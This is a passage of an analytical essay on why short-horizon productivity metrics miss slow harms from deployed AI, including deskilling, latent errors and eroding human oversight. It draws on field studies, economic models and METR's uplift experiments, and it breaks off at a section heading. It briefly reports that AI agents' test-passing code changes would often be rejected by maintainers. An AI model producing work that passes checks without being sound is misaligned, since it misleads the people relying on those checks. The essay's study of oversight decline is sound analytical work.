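# Why short-horizon productivity metrics miss slow-emerging harms from deployed AI systems

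## What does a one-year productivity metric count, and what does it leave out?

Organisations usually judge a deployed artificial intelligence (AI) system by an output metric, which counts the work produced or time saved in a period, such as support tickets closed per hour or code changes merged per week. The evaluation horizon, the length of time after deployment over which they count results, is seldom longer than twelve months. Most of these systems are generative AI, software that writes text or computer code on request, and their output metrics have mostly been good. But some kinds of damage take more than a year to appear, and a deployment can cause such damage while every output metric improves.

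### Output metrics in three fields

Customer support has the simplest metric, problems solved per hour. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support workers as their employer introduced an AI assistant in stages, and found that workers with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. This is a sensible metric because a resolved issue is close to what the employer pays for, but it doesn't show whether the customer had to come back. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tracked returning customers in a four-week randomised trial with 5,940 fairly new support workers at the Chinese retailer Alibaba. Access to the AI cut the time workers took to identify a customer's problem by 7.9% and slightly raised customer ratings. The share of customers who returned with the same problem within three days did not measurably change.

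In software, the usual count is merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that have been accepted into a program. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, estimated that Microsoft engineers who adopted AI coding tools in early 2026 merged about 24% more pull requests over 16 weeks than they otherwise would have. All three work for Microsoft, which sells such tools, but they acknowledge that the metric rewards small, frequent changes and can miss added complexity in the code.

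How much a merge shows about a change depends on who merged it. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, sampled 2,019 pull requests from developers on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. In 95% of cases, developers merged their own changes, and in 90%, no other account had approved the change. A merge on public GitHub therefore mostly shows that the developer thought the work was finished. Many companies require a second reviewer, so these figures may not apply to Microsoft.

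Productivity metrics in medicine tend to measure time. An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. In *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (*JAMA*, April 2026), Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues compared 1,809 clinicians who had scribes with 6,772 who did not, at five American academic health systems. Scribe use was associated with 16 fewer minutes of documentation per eight hours of scheduled patient time and about half an extra visit a week. Clinicians mostly chose whether to adopt the tool, so some of the difference may come from differences between those who adopted it and those who did not. The researchers point out that trainee doctors learn partly by writing notes, and that nobody yet knows how scribes affect that learning.

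Minutes saved are a weaker measure than issues resolved, because time savings can be reported without showing what staff did with the time. DWP (2026), an evaluation of Microsoft's Copilot assistant by the British government's Department for Work and Pensions, estimated a saving of 19 minutes a day. Staff supplied the figures from memory, and the department took no measurements before the trial. Britain's department for business and trade ran a three-month pilot of the same product. Civil Service World's *Copilot* reported that participants noticed time savings, but evaluators found no evidence that these had raised productivity. In a global survey by the consultancy McKinsey, eight in ten respondents said AI had improved their own productivity, but only 37% said it had contributed to their organisation's operating earnings.

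### Why the horizon is about a year

Budgets and many software licences run for a year, so organisations must decide annually whether to keep paying. For example, the Copilot trial at the Department for Work and Pensions ran from October 2024 to March 2025, ending in the same month as the British government's financial year. In late February, the trial's fifth month, the department surveyed users and asked how much they wanted to keep their licences beyond the end of March.

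Companies also favor short horizons when they invest. According to Deloitte's *AI ROI*, a 2025 survey of 1,854 executives in Europe and the Middle East, companies typically expect a technology investment to pay for itself in seven to twelve months. ITPro reported on a survey in which many business leaders wanted measurable returns from AI within months. But Fortune (2025) cited a report in which nearly three in four chief executives said that demands for short-term returns undermine long-term innovation.

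The same executives expect the full benefits to take more than a year. Most of Deloitte's respondents said a typical AI project took two to four years to earn a satisfactory return, and only 6% had seen payback in under a year. In June 2026, the business publisher PYMNTS (2026) surveyed 60 senior technology executives at large American companies. Nearly all of them rated the past twelve months' return as positive, but at least half in every industry group expected full payback to take five to six years. If a deployment's benefits take several years to arrive, there is no good reason to assume that all its harms will appear in the first year.

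Pilots and field studies are often shorter still. Alibaba gave its assistant to every support worker the day after the four-week trial ended, so the study had no comparison group after week four. Rotenstein and colleagues describe their estimates as most robust up to five months after adoption. Murphy-Hill and colleagues note that 16 weeks is long enough to show an early fade in output but not a long-run decline. The quality checks that researchers add to output metrics also cover short periods. The Alibaba researchers looked for repeat contacts within three days, and Hua looked for merged changes reversed within thirty days, so a fault that surfaces in month fourteen would fall outside these checks as well as the study periods.

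### Flows and stocks

A taxi driver who skips every service will take more fares this year, because the car never sits in a garage. The takings are a flow, a quantity that accumulates over a period. The condition of the engine is a stock, a quantity that exists at a moment and carries over into the next period. For any stock,

stock at the end = stock at the start + additions − losses.

Output metrics count flows, such as issues resolved this quarter or changes merged this week. An organisation that uses AI also depends on at least three stocks: the skill of its staff, the soundness of its finished work (such as code, contracts or patient records), and its ability to check what the AI does. Each of these can shrink during a year in which the flows grow, and next year's flows depend on all of them. Company accounts record wear on equipment as depreciation, but they have no standard line for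 a decline in staff skill.

*Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems* (2026) presents a simulation that tracks immediate productivity separately from people's own skill, which it measures when the AI is off. In such a model, output can stay high while skill gradually declines. This shows that the pattern is possible in principle, but field evidence is needed to establish how often it happens in real workplaces.

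### Three slow harms

A slow harm is damage that begins with or after deployment but becomes visible only after the evaluation horizon ends. Whether a harm counts as slow therefore depends partly on how long the firm watches. A firm that watched for three years would notice harms that a firm with a one-year horizon misses.

Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice. A driver who has followed satellite navigation for years can arrive on time every day and still be unable to find the way across town when the phone dies. Detecting the loss requires measuring unaided performance, meaning how well a person does the task with the AI switched off, and a busy workplace seldom has a reason to switch it off. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a group of accountants who had relied on an automated system, one without AI, for more than a decade. When they lost it,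 they had forgotten how to do several routine parts of their job. Something similar may be happening in a radiation oncology service where planning became 15% faster. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians there spoke of their intuition "rusting".

An employer can watch deskilling happen by testing how well people work without AI, so Jacob Sherson of Aarhus University seems too gloomy when he predicts in Communications of the ACM's *The AI Deskilling Paradox* that it "will be visible only in hindsight". Not every lost skill matters, either. Few drivers miss reading maps, and an employer may reasonably let a skill go if nobody will need it again to do the task or check the work.

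A latent error is a fault in finished work that has not yet caused a visible failure. For example, a will that lacks a witness's signature can look complete and sit in a drawer for twenty years, until someone notices the fault after the only person who could have fixed it has died. A related problem in software is technical debt, the future work needed to change and repair software that somebody built or altered using shortcuts. It can grow even when every feature works.

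Many latent errors begin as escaped errors, which pass human checking and reach use. *Queue & AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which AI speeds up the first draft, but some mistakes survive review and create correction work later. A productivity figure that leaves out this work overstates the gain. How much it overstates the gain depends on how many errors escape and how much work each one takes to fix, and a count of finished tasks includes neither number.

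The last of the three harms is a decline in oversight capacity, the ability of the people in charge to notice, understand and correct the AI's mistakes, given their skill, time and attention. A shopkeeper who buys a new till counts the cash every evening for the first month. The till is always right, so the shopkeeper starts counting weekly, and then stops. This is automation complacency, reduced checking of an automated system because it usually works. Takings don't fall and the shopkeeper saves time, but can no longer tell when the till goes wrong. *HAIF* (2026), a proposed framework for managing teams of people and AI, describes a similar decline in offices, where experienced staff catch the AI's errors well at first, but their detection rate falls unnoticed over months of reduced practice. The framework bases this on earlier automation research and adds no measurements of its own.

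These harms can make one another worse. People who no longer do a task find it harder to notice when someone else has done it badly, so more errors get through. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) compares the process to a stack of debts in code, staff capability and the institutions that train people. This is an argument about how the harms are connected, and each harm still needs its own evidence.

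### Assistants and agents

How quickly any of this could happen depends on how much of the task the AI takes over. An AI assistant is a tool that a person directs step by step. Alibaba's assistant, for example, suggested a diagnosis and a solution, which the support worker could send, edit or ignore. Code completion is also an assistant, and it proposes the next few lines as a programmer types. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three company experiments with such a tool, covering 4,867 developers, and estimates that it increased completed tasks by 26%, with a wide margin of error.

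An AI agent carries out a long task alone. *Agentic Much?* (2026) describes how this works in software. A developer assigns the agent a written description of a problem, and the agent returns a pull request, anything from a small fix to a complex new feature. The Microsoft engineers used tools of this kind.

Agents move people from doing the work to checking it. Someone using an assistant still assembles the result and judges each piece as it goes in, whereas an agent takes an instruction and returns a finished product, full of choices it made along the way. The person only says what they want and decides whether they got it. One principal-level Microsoft developer said, "now I can just prompt it and switch to another task", and that other task is often reviewing colleagues' code. Checking the work may also take far longer than producing it. *HAIF* gives the example of a 20-page report that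 an AI can generate in seconds but a person needs hours to validate.

The boundary between assistants and agents is blurry in practice. Support workers at Alibaba sent the AI's suggestions unaltered about three times as often as they edited them, so some were already approving text more than writing it. Still, a shift towards agents makes all three stocks matter more. Staff get less practice, there is more finished work that no person wrote, and catching mistakes before they reach customers depends more on human checking.

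### A dashboard with missing lines

Suppose an insurer gives AI agents to its claims handlers and its programmers. Every number in this table is invented, for illustration only.

| Quantity | Before | After one year | Has a line on the dashboard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims closed per handler per day | 20 | 25 | Yes |
| Code changes merged per week | 60 | 78 | Yes |
| Hours saved per employee per week | 0 | 3 | Yes |
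| Average customer rating, out of 5 | 4.1 | 4.2 | Yes |
| Claims that handlers settle correctly with the AI off | 90% | 80% | No |
| Undiscovered faults in closed claims and live code | 200 | 450 | No |
| Share of the AI's mistakes that reviewers catch | 75% | 60% | No |

The board sees four rising lines and renews the contract. Nobody at the insurer has measured the other three values. A second insurer could show its board the same four lines even though its staff had kept their skills, its files had stayed clean and its reviewers had stayed alert. Both boards would renew on the same figures, and one of them would be wrong to do so. The second insurer's staff might even have improved, since *Generative AI at Work* includes evidence that the support assistant helped workers learn.

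A good first year is good evidence that output rose. How strongly it suggests that no slow harm is under way depends on how often harmful deployments also have good first years. Suppose, again purely for illustration, that 80% of sound deployments have a year like the insurer's, and so do 70% of deployments with a slow harm. A manager who began with even odds should end the year about 53% confident that the deployment is sound. If slow harms are rare, the manager could have been confident from the start, and if they usually reduce output within months, a good year would be reassuring. The insurer's dashboard doesn't show how common these harms are or how long they can coexist with rising output.

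## How can output rise in the first year and fall in the long run?

An AI tool can raise output immediately but wear down its users' skill over the following years. If output still depends partly on that skill, the early gain shrinks and can turn into a loss. Two theoretical papers work out when this would happen. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) models a single worker whose manager decides how much AI to use. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) models a whole workforce whose members choose how much effort to make. Neither paper tracks real workers over time, so the models can show the conditions under which a first-year gain could precede a long-run loss, but not how often this happens.

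### One worker and one manager

In the model that Caosun and Aral posted in April 2026 (they have since revised the paper), a worker's output at any moment is

p = (1 − u)S + (a + bS − gu)u

Here u is the intensity of AI use, from 0 for none to 1 for handing over the whole task, and S is the worker's skill, which equals their unaided performance. The first part of the formula, (1 − u)S, is the work the person does alone, and the rest is the work they do with the AI. The AI contributes an amount a whoever uses it, for example when filling in a standard letter. It contributes a further bS that depends on the user's skill, such as their ability to notice a bad suggestion. The deduction gu grows with use because each extra bit of AI use helps less than the last.

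Skill changes over time according to

dS/dt = k(1 − u)M − kS

where dS/dt is the rate at which skill rises or falls, and M is the worker's full potential, the level they would reach by always working unaided. Practice builds skill through the first term, forgetting removes it through the second, and k sets the speed of both. Without AI, the two terms cancel out when S equals M. With AI use fixed at u, they cancel out at (1 − u)M, so a worker who uses AI for a quarter of the job eventually loses a quarter of their skill. At k = 0.3 a year, a value Caosun and Aral often use for illustration, half of that loss takes about 2.3 years.

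The benefit therefore comes at once while the losses come over several years, and a manager has to weigh one against the other. A manager with a discount rate of d values output t years from now at e^(−dt) times the same output today. At d = 0.1, output five years away counts 61% as much as output today, and at d = 0.5 it counts only 8% as much. Caosun and Aral treat 1/d as a planning horizon, which is ten years at the first rate and two years at the second.

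### Two managers with the same tool

Suppose, for illustration, that a, b, g and M all equal 1 and that k = 0.3 per year. The output formula then reduces to p = S + u − u², and a fully skilled worker without AI produces 1.

A little more AI use adds 1 − 2u to output today. It also costs some practice, and the manager values the resulting loss of future output at k/(d + k). The best level of use makes the two equal:

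u = (1 − k/(d + k))/2

A patient manager with d = 0.1 chooses u = 0.125, and an impatient one with d = 0.5 chooses u = 0.3125. If each keeps u at that level, output t years after adoption differs from the no-AI level by u(e^(−kt) − u). Output is u − u² higher on the first day, but as e^(−kt) shrinks towards zero, the gain turns into a loss that approaches u².

| Change from never using AI (illustrative) | Patient manager, d = 0.1 | Impatient manager, d = 0.5 |
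|---|---|---|
| Output on the first day | +10.9% | +21.5% |
| Average output in year one | +9.2% | +17.2% |
| Output after five years | +1.2% | −2.8% |
| Output in the long run | −1.6% | −9.8% |
| Unaided performance after one year | −3.2% | −8.1% |
| Unaided performance in the long run | −12.5% | −31.3% |

Output falls below the no-AI level after about 6.9 years under the patient manager and after about 3.9 years under the impatient one, where it also falls much further.

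A company that ranked the two policies by first-year output would choose the worse one. The impatient manager's worker stays ahead in current output for about 2.8 years and in total output since adoption for about 6.5 years, so a company comparing five-year totals of cases closed would still choose the worse policy. Testing both workers with the AI off would have ranked the policies correctly in the first year.

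Giving up the AI later also lowers output for years. Suppose the impatient manager's worker has reached the long-run position, with unaided performance at 69% of its old level and output with the AI at 90%. Switching off the AI cuts output by almost a quarter immediately, and the worker then needs about 3.9 years of unaided practice to produce as much as they did with it. A manager judged on this year's output would therefore keep the AI.

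### A loss accepted and a loss imposed

The patient manager knows from the start that the worker will end up 1.6% less productive, and goes ahead anyway. Caosun and Aral call this outcome steady-state loss. It needn't be a mistake, since someone who takes a lump sum now in exchange for a slightly smaller pension makes the same kind of choice. In the illustrative example, weighted at d = 0.1, the gains of the early years exceed all the later losses by about eight weeks of normal output. Caosun and Aral prove more generally that a worker who sets their own AI use, and whose only stake in their skill is the output it produces, can't end up worse off by their own reckoning, because they could always have chosen to use none.

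Suppose the impatient manager, who plans two years ahead, chooses u for a worker who plans ten years ahead (d = 0.1). Setting u at 0.3125 is worth about ten extra weeks of output by the manager's discount rate, but it is a loss of about ten weeks by the worker's, which leaves the worker worse off than without the AI. Caosun and Aral reserve the term "augmentation trap" for this case, in which the AI lowers the worker's lifetime welfare as the worker would judge it. With these illustrative numbers, the worker falls into the trap whenever the manager's discount rate is above 0.3, which means a planning horizon shorter than about 3.3 years.

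This calculation equates the worker's welfare with their output, which is a strong assumption. Someone on a fixed salary may lose nothing until they look for another job, and in the meantime the employer bears the loss. Caosun and Aral also allow for this case, in which the manager still makes the decision but long-term shareholders bear the loss.

They also prove that a more impatient manager chooses more AI at every level of worker skill, as long as both parties would choose something between no AI and full automation. In their illustration, a manager who expects to stay three years sets AI use at 0.26, while a worker planning a ten-year career would set it at 0.14. Skill settles at 0.75 of potential with the manager's choice, compared with 0.86 with the worker's.

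A short horizon also affects which workflow a manager chooses. For example, a law firm can have its associates draft their own analysis before they see the AI's version. This is slower, so it lowers a, but it makes the result depend more on the associate's judgment, which raises b and keeps the associate in practice. A manager with a quarterly target has little reason to accept the delay.

Workers can cause the problem too, since one whose promotion depends on this quarter's figures may overuse AI without being told to. Even a perfectly patient manager can choose too much AI by ignoring what the skill is worth to the worker at other firms. For example, a software engineer in a city with many employers needs to be able to code to change jobs, but the firm's accounts don't include that value.

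Companies in Deloitte's survey expected quick payback, which suggests that many managers are impatient. But a payback target doesn't show how heavily a firm discounts the future, since a firm can demand quick returns and still care about its staff in year five. Caosun and Aral propose a direct test, in which a company randomly assigns some managers to short-term bonuses and others to multi-year ones. They predict heavier AI use and more skill loss in the short-term group, but only where the deployment is already close to long-run loss. Short-termism is a believable cause of overuse, though the case for it so far is mostly theoretical.

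### When the AI contributes more

In the example, adoption and long-run output both depend on a, the AI's own contribution. With b = 1, a manager uses the AI only if a is greater than kM/(d + k), the future loss from the first small reduction in practice. This threshold is 0.75 for the patient manager and 0.375 for the impatient one, so impatient managers also adopt weaker tools. If the manager doesn't hand over the whole task, output settles below the no-AI level when a is between the threshold and 2M − kM/(d + k). This range is 0.75 to 1.25 for the patient manager and 0.375 to 1.625 for the impatient one.

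With a raised to 1.5, again for illustration, first-year output rises by 37% under the patient manager and by 45% under the impatient one. In the long run, output settles 4.7% above the no-AI level under the patient manager and 3.5% below it under the impatient one. Both departments use the same tool, and the one it harms in the long run again has the better first year.

Above 1.625, the long-run loss disappears for both. Unaided performance still falls as AI use rises, but the AI more than makes up for this deskilling.

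The exception is when the AI's benefit barely diminishes as use grows. A manager may then automate the whole task even though the AI alone produces less than a fully skilled person, in which case skill falls to zero and output is permanently lower. Caosun and Aral give customer service scripting as an example of this, and entry-level financial analysis with AI drafts as an example of ordinary steady-state loss. They classify experienced doctors using diagnostic AI, and fully automated data entry, as lasting gains. These classifications are based on judgment rather than measurement, and the customer service one is in some tension with the evidence in *Generative AI at Work* that support workers learned from their assistant.

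When b is greater than 1, skilled workers gain more from the AI, so a worker who loses skill should use it less, and the renewed practice limits the loss. When b is less than 1, the least skilled workers gain most and should use the AI most, which erodes their skill further. If this effect is strong enough, the workforce splits permanently. In one illustration, workers who start below about a third of their potential end with no skill, while those who start above it reach their full potential.

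### Better at every skill level, worse on average

Aouad and colleagues reach a similar result in a model without a manager. Each person chooses how much effort to put into a task. Output depends on that effort plus what their skill and the AI contribute together, with diminishing returns. People stop adding effort when a little more isn't worth the trouble, and a better AI lets them reach that point with less effort. At any fixed level of skill, output therefore stays the same or rises as the AI improves.

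But skill changes over time. People move up through skill levels more slowly when they put in less effort, and they slip down at a constant rate. Aouad and colleagues prove that more AI assistance shifts the long-run distribution of skill downwards, and that average output can fall as a result. The following numbers are invented to illustrate this.

| Illustrative workforce | Weaker AI | Stronger AI, first months | Stronger AI, years later |
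|---|---|---|---|
| Cases per week, lower-skill worker | 60 | 66 | 66 |
| Cases per week, higher-skill worker | 100 | 105 | 105 |
| Share of workers with higher skill | 70% | 70% | 40% |
| Average cases per week | 88 | 93.3 | 81.6 |

Workers at both skill levels produce more with the stronger AI, but average output still ends up lower because more people are at the less productive level. This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within every subgroup reverses in the combined data. Even a careful analyst could easily miss the harm, because comparing workers of equal current skill is usually good practice. Here that comparison would show a benefit at both levels and hide the harm, which consists of people changing level.

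Output rises at first and falls in the long run only if AI assistance slows people's progress up the skill ladder by a larger proportion than it raises output, and skills fade quickly enough. Aouad and colleagues think this pattern is unlikely for foundational skills, which people seldom forget, and more likely for recent and advanced ones, such as knowledge of an unfamiliar programming library. The pattern disappears if progress depends on something other than effort.

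When there are only two skill levels and both conditions are met, long-run output rises, falls and then rises again as the AI gets better. A company could therefore be worse off with a middling tool than with a weak or an excellent one. This fits Caosun and Aral's finding that a large enough contribution from the AI removes the loss.

Average output can fall even when people plan ahead, though the conditions are somewhat stricter. In the main version of Aouad and colleagues' model, people choose their effort without thinking about next year's skill. In another version they do think about it, and low-skill workers try harder as a result.

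The paper also describes how AI can reduce output even if skill stays constant. If the AI sometimes fails and people set their effort before they know whether it has, a more capable tool can lead them to cut their effort so much that output falls. This drop would happen straight away, so an ordinary first-year metric has a fair chance of detecting it, whereas the loss through skill emerges slowly.

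### How much depends on the assumptions

The most doubtful assumption in both models is that the AI's quality stays fixed while skill declines. If the impatient manager in the illustrative example keeps AI use at 0.3125 while the AI's own contribution, a, gradually rises from 1 to just over 1.31, the long-run loss vanishes. An improvement of about a third over several years seems plausible. But the manager would probably use a better tool more, and a would then have to reach 1.625 to eliminate the loss. Caosun and Aral also note that b can drift down as users get comfortable and start accepting whatever the AI suggests, which could push a good deployment towards long-run loss.

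Catrinescu (2026), in *The Capability Transfer*, extends Caosun and Aral's model to a firm with junior and senior staff, and assumes that the share of tasks AI can handle grows each year. In the baseline scenario, the firm loses no output until 2032. The loss then reaches 1.5% of its tasks by 2035 and 9% by 2050, because too few juniors become seniors. Improving AI postpones the loss but doesn't remove it. However, Catrinescu has no measurement of how quickly AI takes over work that depends on experience, and assumes that only unaided practice with real consequences produces new experts, so the dates are best read as one scenario. In a related model, Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, also value skill as a backup for when an improving AI fails.

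Caosun and Aral's model also uses the same rate, k, for learning and forgetting. They show with much more general formulas that a long-run loss can arise without this assumption, whenever a small initial amount of AI use raises output by less than the output eventually lost through the skill it displaces. How soon output falls below the no-AI level depends on how fast skill fades. If the impatient manager keeps AI use at 0.3125, it takes about 11.6 years when skill fades at a rate of 0.1 a year. At a rate of 1, it takes 14 months, and the loss might well show up in the next annual review. Whether deskilling counts as a slow harm therefore depends on a rate that probably varies a great deal between jobs. If people relearn half as fast as they forget, the worker who gives up the AI needs nearly eight years to regain their previous output, instead of 3.9.

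Neither model includes retraining, though people can practise by working without AI. The results are therefore probably too pessimistic, because a firm wouldn't have to restore all the lost skill. In the illustrative example, training that permanently restored just under a third of it would return the impatient manager's worker to the no-AI level of output, before counting the cost of the training. Caosun and Aral suggest regular unaided work, much as pilots keep up their manual flying. Robert Shumsky and Alva Taylor, who worked on another 2026 model of fading expertise, seem less hopeful. In the Tuck School of Business's *All Knowledge in Practice*, they explain why traditional training and incentives may no longer be enough and advise leaders to test whether their people can still spot errors.

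A more basic objection is that Caosun and Aral assume AI use always reduces skill on balance. They acknowledge that this excludes tools that teach, and that someone who forgets how to write routine code may get better at designing systems or judging the AI's output. If the new skills are useful and last, the worker could end up more productive even where the model predicts a loss.

Finding out where a real deployment stands requires values for a, b and k. Researchers have measured falls in unaided performance in a few groups, including doctors who perform colonoscopies, which gives some idea of how quickly skill can fade. For b, Caosun and Aral used the importance of judgment in each occupation as a rough stand-in and applied it to the seven published experiments that had enough data to classify. It separated the three in which AI helped less skilled workers more from the two in which it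 helped skilled workers more. That supports the model's account of who gains at first, but it doesn't test the predicted decline, as Caosun and Aral acknowledge. They know of no database that measures a, and they write that there is no practical test yet for whether a particular deployment has crossed into long-run loss.

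## Why do ordinary studies and dashboards fail to see late harm?

A company that can't measure a, b or k can detect a loss by watching its results only if the loss would show up in the results it records. There are several reasons why it might not. Most of them make AI look better than it is, but one, the difficulty of finding people who will still work without AI, has probably made it look worse.

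### Faults that surface after the count

Right-censoring happens when observation ends before an event has occurred, so late events go uncounted. A carmaker that judged this year's model by the breakdowns customers reported before New Year would miss most of the model's breakdowns, including nearly all of those in cars sold in December.

How much a firm misses depends on the delay. Assume, for illustration, that latent errors take three years on average to surface, and that an error still hidden is equally likely to surface in any coming month, however old it is. (Statisticians call this an exponential delay.) If the firm produces its work evenly through a year, the share of that year's errors that has surfaced T years after the year began is

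1 − 3(e^(1/3) − 1)e^(−T/3)

for any T of at least 1. The share is only 15% at the end of the year, when the average piece of work is six months old, and about 78% after five years.

A delay like this can make a harmful deployment look beneficial. In the invented ledger below, AI raises a year's output from 100 units to 120 and the share of faulty units from 2% to 5%. Each faulty unit takes 8 units of work to repair once the fault surfaces. AI therefore adds 20 units of output immediately and 32 units of repair work, most of which comes later.

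| Time since the year began (illustrative) | Faults surfaced | Output net of repairs, without AI | Output net of repairs, with AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 15% | 97.6 | 112.8 | +16% |
| 2 years | 39% | 93.7 | 101.2 | +8% |
| 3 years | 56% | 91.0 | 93.0 | +2% |
| 5 years | 78% | 87.6 | 82.8 | −6% |
| All faults surfaced | 100% | 84.0 | 72.0 | −14% |

Work done with AI stays ahead of work done without it for about three and a half years. A firm that stops measuring after twelve months records a 16% gain on work that ends up 14% less valuable.

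Real accounts make the first year look even better, because firms usually count a repair in the year they make it. Before adopting AI, the firm in this example uses 16 units a year on repairs, mostly to older work, which leaves a net output of 84. In its first year with AI, most of the faults that surface still come from work done before adoption, so repairs rise only to about 21 units and net output goes up by 18%. Annual net output doesn't fall below 84 until the fourth year. By then the firm has probably changed many other things that could explain the drop.

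A careful firm would get some warning from comparing fault counts before and after adopting AI. The same 15% of faults surfaces by year end with or without AI, so the early counts are in the right proportion even though the repair bill so far is well below the eventual cost. With 1,000 units of work before AI and 1,200 after, the firm would know of about three faults before and nine after. A difference between counts this small can arise by chance, and the comparison is also unreliable if the AI's mistakes take longer to surface than a person's.

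Right-censoring matters much less when faults surface quickly. If the average delay in the ledger were three months instead of three years, about three-quarters of the faults would surface by year end, and the first-year result would already be about 5% worse with AI.

### Output as a stand-in for later results

When a firm can't wait for the result it cares about, it uses a surrogate outcome, which is an earlier measurement that stands in for that result. Doctors have long known that this can go wrong. In the late 1980s, a large American trial tested drugs meant to suppress irregular heartbeats in heart attack survivors. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats, but patients who took them were more likely to die than those who didn't.

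In 1989, the biostatistician Ross Prentice set out when an early measure can safely replace a late one. The early measure must predict the later outcome and capture the treatment's whole effect on it. This means that once you know someone's early result, also knowing whether they had the treatment should not improve your prediction of their later outcome.

Output meets this condition only if AI affects the future solely by changing how much work people finish. In the invented ledger, AI also affects how much repair work follows. Suppose a larger team without AI also finishes 120 units, with faults in 2% of them. The two teams have the same output, but the team with AI faces 48 units of repairs and the team without it about 19.

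AI can also affect later results through workers' skills, even when today's output is unchanged. *Borrowed expertise*, from the American think tank Brookings, compares two junior analysts who write indistinguishable memos, one with a lot of AI help and one without. Only the unaided analyst gets the practice that builds expertise. This is an argument rather than a measurement, but it shows that counting memos couldn't detect a difference in skill if there were one.

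Measures that seem much closer to quality can fail too. Programmers often judge AI-written code by whether it passes automated tests. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reports in its *Notes* that the software's maintainers would reject roughly half of the test-passing changes that recent AI agents wrote for one popular benchmark. To compare AI with human programmers, you would also need to know how often maintainers reject human code that passes the same tests.

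Code volume is a weaker guide. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa of METR estimated from this that each researcher plausibly achieves more than twice as much as before. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

One reason for the gap is that people do more of whatever AI makes easy. In *Task Substitution and Uplift* (May 2026), METR distinguished AI's effect on the tasks people used to do, on the tasks they do now, and on the value of their work, and showed that the three can differ substantially. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week, even though the project hardly needed one. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent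 reported working three times as fast with AI. The median reported increase in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording of the question.

The problem gets worse when managers turn the metric into a target. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once people use it for control, which is now known as Goodhart's law. A programmer whose bonus depends on merged changes can split one change into three, and a support worker can mark an issue as resolved too soon. AI makes some of this gaming almost effortless, since it can produce extra code or documents in seconds. A metric that tracked real value during a pilot, when nobody's pay depended on it, may stop tracking it after the rollout.

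### People who won't work without AI

The obvious solution is to compare people who have AI with people who don't, for long enough that late harm can appear. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) note that trials of how AI access affects human performance increasingly inform decisions about governing and deploying advanced AI, but these trials are becoming harder to run, at least in software.

In METR's first experiment with software developers, in early 2025, sixteen experienced programmers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers thought AI had sped them up, and their estimates of its effect on their time were, on average, about 40 percentage points too favourable.

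The slowdown estimate is out of date because the tools have since improved enormously, and it was never precise. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, assumed that results would vary between studies as much as they do in medical and economic trials. On that assumption, the experiment was compatible with both large slowdowns and large speed-ups, and the probability that AI slowed such developers on average was between 66% and 79%.

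The gap between felt and measured speed may be less outdated, since it concerns people's judgment rather than the tools. It is a reason to distrust any dashboard that takes "hours saved" from staff surveys, as the Department for Work and Pensions did. If experienced programmers can't tell whether a tool is slowing them down this week, they seem unlikely to notice a gradual loss of skill over three years. But METR knows of no other study that has collected both survey answers and experimental results from the same people on the same measure, so the evidence for the gap comes from only sixteen developers.

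METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with better tools and more people. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explained that they no longer trusted its results, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part rather than work without AI.

Between 30% and 50% of the developers who took part told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. Another finished none of the tasks for which METR had ruled out AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made these problems worse.

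In the raw results, tasks took 18% less time with AI among the ten developers who had returned from the first experiment, and 4% less among 47 new ones, but both confidence intervals ran from a clear speed-up to a 9% slowdown. METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger, because the missing people and tasks were those that AI helped most. As a hypothetical example, if ten tasks took equally long without AI, and AI saved 10% of the time on six of them and 60% on the other four, the average saving would be 30%, but a trial without those four tasks would measure only 10%.

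This failure made AI look worse in the short run. For slow harms, the greater problem is that the study loses evidence about the people who drop out. A developer might refuse to work without AI because it now helps so much, because unaided work has become tedious, or because their unaided performance has slipped. METR's interviews and surveys mainly support the first explanation, but ruling out the last would require watching these developers work without AI, which they refuse to do. METR adds that trials may become more expensive as the extra effort of working without AI grows.

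METR's more recent estimates rely on other kinds of evidence, including a 2026 survey. The median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable a year later, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR's first experiment, which was under way in March 2025, found a slowdown, though the survey covered different people and measured perceived value rather than time. METR's staff, who know about the earlier gap, reported the smallest gains of any group.

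In November 2026, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* described a pilot in which all participants tried to speed up the same program for training an AI model. Participants with Anthropic's Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Giving everyone a fixed task stops people from holding back tasks they would hate to do by hand. But both groups had AI, so the pilot measured how much better one model is than the other and couldn't show what people do without either.

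Better access to internal evidence doesn't necessarily settle the question. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR examine internal evidence of how much AI was speeding up its research. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, so outsiders can't easily check the conclusions.

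### Comparison groups that change too

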